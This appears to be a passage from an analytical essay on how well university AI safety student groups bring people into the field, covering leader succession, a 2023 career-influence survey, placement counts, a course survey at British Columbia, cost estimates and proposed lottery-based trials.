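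Wisconsin's founder wanted his group to last, and Georgia Tech shows why that can matter. Khire, the first-year student who got into research there, would have been in high school when the group started. If the group had closed when its founder left, Khire would have had to find another way into research.

Members can also influence one another when a founder has left or is about to leave. At Harvard, Wu told fellow member Naomi Bashkansky that he couldn't see himself leaving the academic career path. She replied that he had a duty to use his abilities where they could make a difference, even if academia would be more comfortable. By March 2024 he was running the group and planning a career in AI safety. This is one story, told by friends, but an introductory course alone might not have had the same effect.

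How soon powerful AI arrives affects this choice less than one might expect. The strategy post favored graduate students and skilled researchers, but one reader replied that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the best work, so undergraduates might be the better choice even over two years. If so, a group that keeps meeting new undergraduates could also be useful if powerful AI arrives soon.

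What organizers give up also varies a great deal from person to person. Lucy and Josh concluded that organizing is not the most efficient use of an experienced safety researcher's time but can be an excellent choice for someone new to the field. It let them meet people who already worked on AI safety. Justice, the doctoral student who taught their programming course, would otherwise have worked as a teaching assistant and thought the course was the better option because it took less time and was a chance to revise the basics. Paid safety research would have been better still, but a funder had turned down Justice's application.

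If running a group mainly helps people at the start of their careers, an organizer who has become a capable researcher should pass the job to somebody who will learn more from it. This is a good argument for changing leaders often, since four leaders who each serve a year will probably gain more between them than one founder who stays for four. But the group then has to manage a handover every year, and each one can go wrong.

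When nobody wants to take over a group, it can do much less, perhaps running a single reading group that two members would enjoy leading. The former Oxford leader came to favor this kind of narrow plan, with a low bar for success and an open list of things the group would not do. If nobody wants to lead even one reading group, letting the group close is better than pressing a reluctant student into a miserable year. The last organizers should still leave the mailing list, passwords and teaching notes with a professor or a nearby group, so that the next student to start one has less to rebuild.

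## What surveys and placement counts say about careers

The main argument for AI safety student groups is that they bring people into the field who would not have come otherwise. Organizers usually support it with a 2023 survey of what influenced people's careers, or with counts of members who went on to jobs and fellowships. These figures show that many people in the field were once in a student group, but they don't measure the groups' counterfactual effect, because they don't show how many of those people would have entered the field anyway.

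### The 2023 survey

When the AI Safety Seeding Initiative launched in July 2026, its organizers cited a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks. They wrote that involvement in a university group was "the single most common career influence".

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran that survey. Asya, who works on the foundation's team that funds student groups and other ways of bringing people into the field, published the main results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical and policy organizations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. Some respondents were therefore likely to work on catastrophic risks but had not yet started.

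Respondents answered an open-ended question about the four most important influences on their current career path. The foundation's staff then sorted the answers into categories by hand.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
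| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| MATS, the mentored research program | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, taken online | 5 | 2% |

The open question is a strength because respondents didn't pick "university group" from a list. But the ranking depends on the staff's categories, which combined all university groups and counted each author's writing separately. Six authors in the full table (Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander) have 101 mentions between them. Some respondents must have named more than one, so the number who credited reading could be above or below 82. With broader categories, "books and blogs" might have come first.

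The published table also has no row for friends, partners or family, although Asya mentions "my partner" as an example of an answer. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reached a much broader set of people in effective altruism and asked a different question, what had most helped people to have a positive impact. Personal contacts came first at 38.7% and EA groups fourth at 25.6%. That is still a reason to be careful with "single most common", and the 2023 results support the narrower claim that university groups came first among the programs, organizations and authors in the table.

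*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists other weaknesses. The foundation found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that bring people into the field. Respondents also knew the foundation was asking, so they may have more easily recalled programs it funded. Asya's team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but the published percentages appear to be uncorrected.

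Other people tend to leave out these cautions when they repeat the result. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that over 60% of several hundred people in the field cited a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. Asya's figure is 60% and covers only projects the foundation was funding, so "over 60%" may well be right if other projects are included. But the 80,000 Hours piece does not mention that 80,000 Hours came second in the survey.

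### Which university groups people meant

The table does not separate EA groups from AI safety groups. Most of the 82 respondents probably meant EA groups, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022 and the first AI safety groups had barely started by then. Asya also writes that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023 than do now.

The foundation's 2020 survey supports this reading. Respondents credited 66 groups, nearly all of them EA groups and a few of them AI safety reading groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of all the credit given to groups. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, so part of the effect they reported came from organizing a group rather than attending one.

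The Seeding Initiative uses the 2023 result to argue for new AI safety groups at places such as Michigan State and Tulane. But that result is about EA groups, and much of the evidence probably comes from a few famous universities. The survey did not test whether it carries over to AI safety groups elsewhere. It may, because an AI safety group can offer the same friends and introductions, and students don't need an interest in EA to find it.

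The survey also sampled people who had already entered the field or were close to doing so. The percentage would be the same whether the 82 respondents came from groups with 500 members or 50,000. The survey therefore can't show how many members change careers, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether to start another group.

### Three careers from Harvard

Asya also asked nine people with useful jobs in the field how they got there, and acknowledges that the selection is cherry-picked. Three of them credited AI safety students at Harvard. The others who mentioned university groups meant EA groups, including those at Cambridge, Oxford and Queensland.

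Before Adam Kaufman joined the Harvard group, he thought superintelligence would be frightening but did not expect it in his lifetime. He took the group's reading course, made most of his close friends there, and met Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, at a retreat with the MIT group. He then did MATS at Redwood and still works there. He called the Harvard group "probably fairly counterfactual", meaning that without it he would probably not have ended up where he is.

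Gabriel Wu, the group's former director, now works on alignment at OpenAI. He said older students pushed him to apply for things and made sure he did not "get lost along the way". Max Nadeau, who works at Coefficient Giving making grants for technical safety research, vaguely wanted to work on AI risk and learned at Harvard that other people were already doing it.

These accounts are more informative than a ticked survey box because they describe how the influence worked. In all three, personal contact mattered more than the syllabus. But Kaufman and Nadeau had worried about advanced AI since before university, and Wu received a copy of *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk, when he arrived as a first-year student. All three might have found the field later by another route. People are not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise, and they tend to give generous credit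 to a club where they met their friends.

### What a placement count includes

Georgia Tech's group has the clearest recent figure. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* reports more than 15 members "placed in paid fellowships & full-time roles" since the group's previous update. The organizers call it an outlier year, so this count is not a reliable annual rate.

The definition covers very different outcomes, from a fellowship that may last a few months to a full-time job that may last years. The retrospective's list of where members went includes MATS, METR, Meta's alignment team, grants from Coefficient Giving, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, but it doesn't give a number for each. Someone at a state legislature may be working on AI policy or on something unrelated to AI.

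The list also includes "many SPAR streams", which are projects in the part-time research program. It is unclear whether the 15 include SPAR participants. If they do, the figure mixes people who changed careers with people who took on a project alongside their classes.

Some of the 15 people placed had joined the group in earlier years, so dividing 15 by the 169 people accepted onto its courses that year, which gives 9%, does not produce a valid success rate. Parv Mahajan, one of the three success stories in the retrospective, was already an organizer the year before. Another, Glenn, is presumably the doctoral student Glenn Matlin, who has since gone through MATS and begun setting up an organization. He already had research of his own when the organizers first sat down with him, so the group may have changed what he worked on, but it did not make him a researcher.

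A count of 15 also doesn't distinguish people the group recruited from those who would have taken the same path without much help, and most of the group's likely long-term members had shown an interest early. The group probably contributed to at least one career, since one reader who went on to safety fellowships and now works towards a full-time career in the field commented that it had played "a substantial role" in introducing them to the subject.

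The groups at Harvard, MIT, Berkeley and Cambridge do not appear to have published a comparable count of former members working in the field. The Cambridge group names employers but gives no numbers, and the Harvard and MIT groups list research papers rather than people. Kairos does not seem to have published a total for members of the groups it supports either.

Supporters point instead to how quickly some students find jobs. The Seeding Initiative's organizers say it is "not uncommon" for top students to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to 12 months. The Chicago organizer who argued with Georgia Tech's organizer estimated that a first-year student with no research experience would need three years or more. Both can be right if they have different students in mind. But a student hired within a year must already have had most of the necessary skills, so the group probably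 supplied a reason to use them on AI safety and an introduction to someone who was hiring.

### Sharing the credit

Kaufman went through a reading course, a retreat, MATS and an internship. Suppose he needed all four to get his job. Then each can truthfully claim a counterfactual effect of one career, and a funder who adds up the four reports will count his career four times.

Adding up the effects of separate programs can also understate their combined effect. If a student would have found the field through either the campus group or an online course, closing only one would change nothing, so each has an effect of zero. But if both closed, the student would not find the field. A funder should therefore ask what would happen if it stopped paying for one program while the others continued, and should not add together the answers for different programs.

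Student groups now send many members on to other programs, so several programs can count the same person. Georgia Tech's organizers helped to build SPAR, for example, and a member who goes from their course to SPAR and then to MATS could appear in three sets of results. The group has the strongest claim to credit when it found someone the later programs would never have heard from, and a weaker one for a doctoral student who would have seen the MATS advertisement anyway.

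Programs often get people into AI safety sooner than they would have got there otherwise. Catherine Brewer, now at Coefficient Giving, guessed that her friends in Oxford's EA group led her to take AI safety seriously about six months earlier. Her colleague Julian Hazell thought he would probably have reached AI governance eventually, but a grant and a fellowship got him there much faster.

Years of work are a better unit than careers for comparing such cases. A group that brings 15 people into the field six months early adds seven and a half years of work, while a group that brings in one person who would otherwise have spent 30 years in finance adds 30. A placement count would record 15 for the first group and one for the second.

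### The British Columbia group's question

Lucy and Josh, who founded the group at the University of British Columbia, surveyed participants about their career intentions at the first and last sessions of their technical course, which few other organizers seem to have done. Participants anonymously rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." The survey got 22 answers at the first session and 16 at the last.

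The difference was not big, and Josh concluded that the course might have had a modest effect on career plans but was unlikely to have had a large one. He had started the group partly because he hoped that students think so little about their careers that a strong argument would redirect many of them. His results count against that hope, at least for one course in one term.

Even a modest rise could be misleading. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match a person's first answer to their last. The people who stop attending are also probably less committed. If 16 people start with an average of 3.5 and stay, while six start with an average of 2.5 and leave, the overall average rises from about 3.2 to 3.5 without anybody changing their mind.

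However, an intention is a crude measure after seven sessions. A student may need a year, an internship and several conversations before a new career seems realistic. By the time Josh and Lucy wrote their account, more than 50 people had taken part in their group's programs, and Josh knew of about seven who were working in AI safety. He and Lucy had begun the year hoping to get one to three students excited about the field. Josh guessed that the group had helped cause at least some of the seven career decisions, but he did not credit it with all of them.

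Students' participation during the year was less encouraging. When the organizers offered an optional project over the reading break, a few people expressed interest but nobody did one. Two people attended a small hackathon in the week before final exams. The organizers admit the timing was terrible, so the low turnout is weak evidence of what the same students would have done in a quieter month.

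Overall, Lucy and Josh judge that organizing "doesn't reliably change students' career plans". This is more cautious than the Seeding Initiative's description of university groups as among the most reliable producers of AI safety talent. Both claims can be true, because a group can reliably attract future researchers but only occasionally be the reason they became researchers.

### How much one extra person would be worth

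Asya's case for this kind of work starts from the "multiplier effect". If you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life, you nearly double what you would have achieved alone. Asya says this depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people like yourself. Surveys and placement counts are supposed to support the claim that such people are easy to persuade.

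A hypothetical group with four unpaid organizers, each working ten hours a week for 30 weeks, would use 1,200 hours of their time a year. At $25 an hour, about what Open Philanthropy used to pay, that time is worth $30,000. With another $10,000 for food, rooms and books, the year would cost roughly $40,000.

| People placed | Would have entered anyway | Extra people | Cost per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
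| 15 | 5 | 10 | $4,000 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | $8,000 |
| 15 | 14 | 1 | $40,000 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | No benefit to set against the cost |

The placement count is the same in every row. Doubling the $10,000 spent on food, rooms and books would raise the cost per extra person by a quarter, while changing the guess about what members would otherwise have done can multiply it by ten. Most groups will not place 15 people in a year. But a cheap group that adds one person every four years would spend $160,000 per extra person, which may still be reasonable if that person does decades of good work. It is probably not worth the money if the person only arrives six months earlier than they otherwise would have.

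Expensive groups need much better results. Open Philanthropy's $1.17 million grant for running the Harvard and MIT groups would have to bring in about 29 extra people to match a rate of one per $40,000. Kaufman, Wu and Nadeau may be three of them, and there are surely others, but nobody has published a total.

The calculation also assumes that an extra person in AI safety is a gain. One commenter on Asya's essay asked why someone with years of experience in public health or feeding the homeless should switch, and reported meeting dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to do so. In reply, someone agreed that some people should stay where they are, but pointed to two doctors who had moved from public health and were doing exceptional work on AI risk. The counterfactual effect of a career change includes the loss of the work the person would otherwise have done. This loss is usually smaller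 for undergraduates, since few have a decade of experience to give up, but it still counts if the student would have become a good epidemiologist.

Another commenter guessed that perhaps half the people who start in AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, which would make recruiting beginners a poor use of time. Others replied that much of the field's value lies outside research, and the commenter agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communications. If the guess is even partly right, a research placement in 2026 is worth less than one in 2022, and groups that count only technical roles are counting those that would lose the most value.

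### A test the groups could run

Groups that reject some applicants already have most of what they need for a better test of whether their courses affect careers, because they can compare the people they rejected with those they accepted. Georgia Tech's group, for example, rejected about 164 applicants to its two courses in fall 2025. Its organizers could check in two years what both sets of applicants are doing.

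A fair comparison would be between applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed, because accepted applicants as a whole were presumably stronger. It should also separate undergraduates from doctoral students, since Georgia Tech accepted the two groups at different rates that term.

A lottery would be better still. Organizers would accept the clear favorites, decline the clear mismatches, and draw names for the remaining places. Only chance would then determine which borderline applicants were admitted and which were turned away. This would be at least as fair to applicants as a noisy decision, and it would save organizers time choosing between similar applications.

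A single club could not learn much this way. If 15% of the people who won the draw later entered the field, compared with 5% of those who lost, a trial would need about 140 winners and 140 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most clubs have perhaps a dozen borderline places a term. Kairos could pool the results of ten or more clubs and pay someone to do the follow-up, which students about to graduate will not do.

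The organizers would need to agree in advance on what counts as entering the field. They might record full-time jobs, paid fellowships and part-time projects separately, and how long each lasted. They should ask permission on the application form to look up every applicant's public career profile, because rejected applicants are less likely to answer an email from the club that rejected them. Some rejected applicants will take BlueDot Impact's online course or get a place the following term. They should stay in the comparison, because these are part of what happens when someone doesn't get a place. The result would therefore show the effect of getting one place, not the effect of learning about AI safety compared with not learning about it.

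The lottery also would not measure what a group does for its keenest students, who would never be in the draw, or for people who come only to dinners. The Seeding Initiative is unusually well placed to measure this, because it has 36 priority universities and too few people to work on them all at once. If it chose at random which half to approach first, Kairos could count how many students from each half applied to SPAR over the next two years, and how many were accepted. Some universities in the first half would fail to produce a founder, and students at some in the second half would start a group unaided, so any difference between the halves would understate the effect of a working group.

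A small club could repeat the British Columbia question on paper and ask each participant to write a private code on both forms, so that the answers can be paired. It could also ask at the first session, before any reading, what people expect to be doing in three years, so that it doesn't later credit the course with bringing in students who already expected to do AI safety research.
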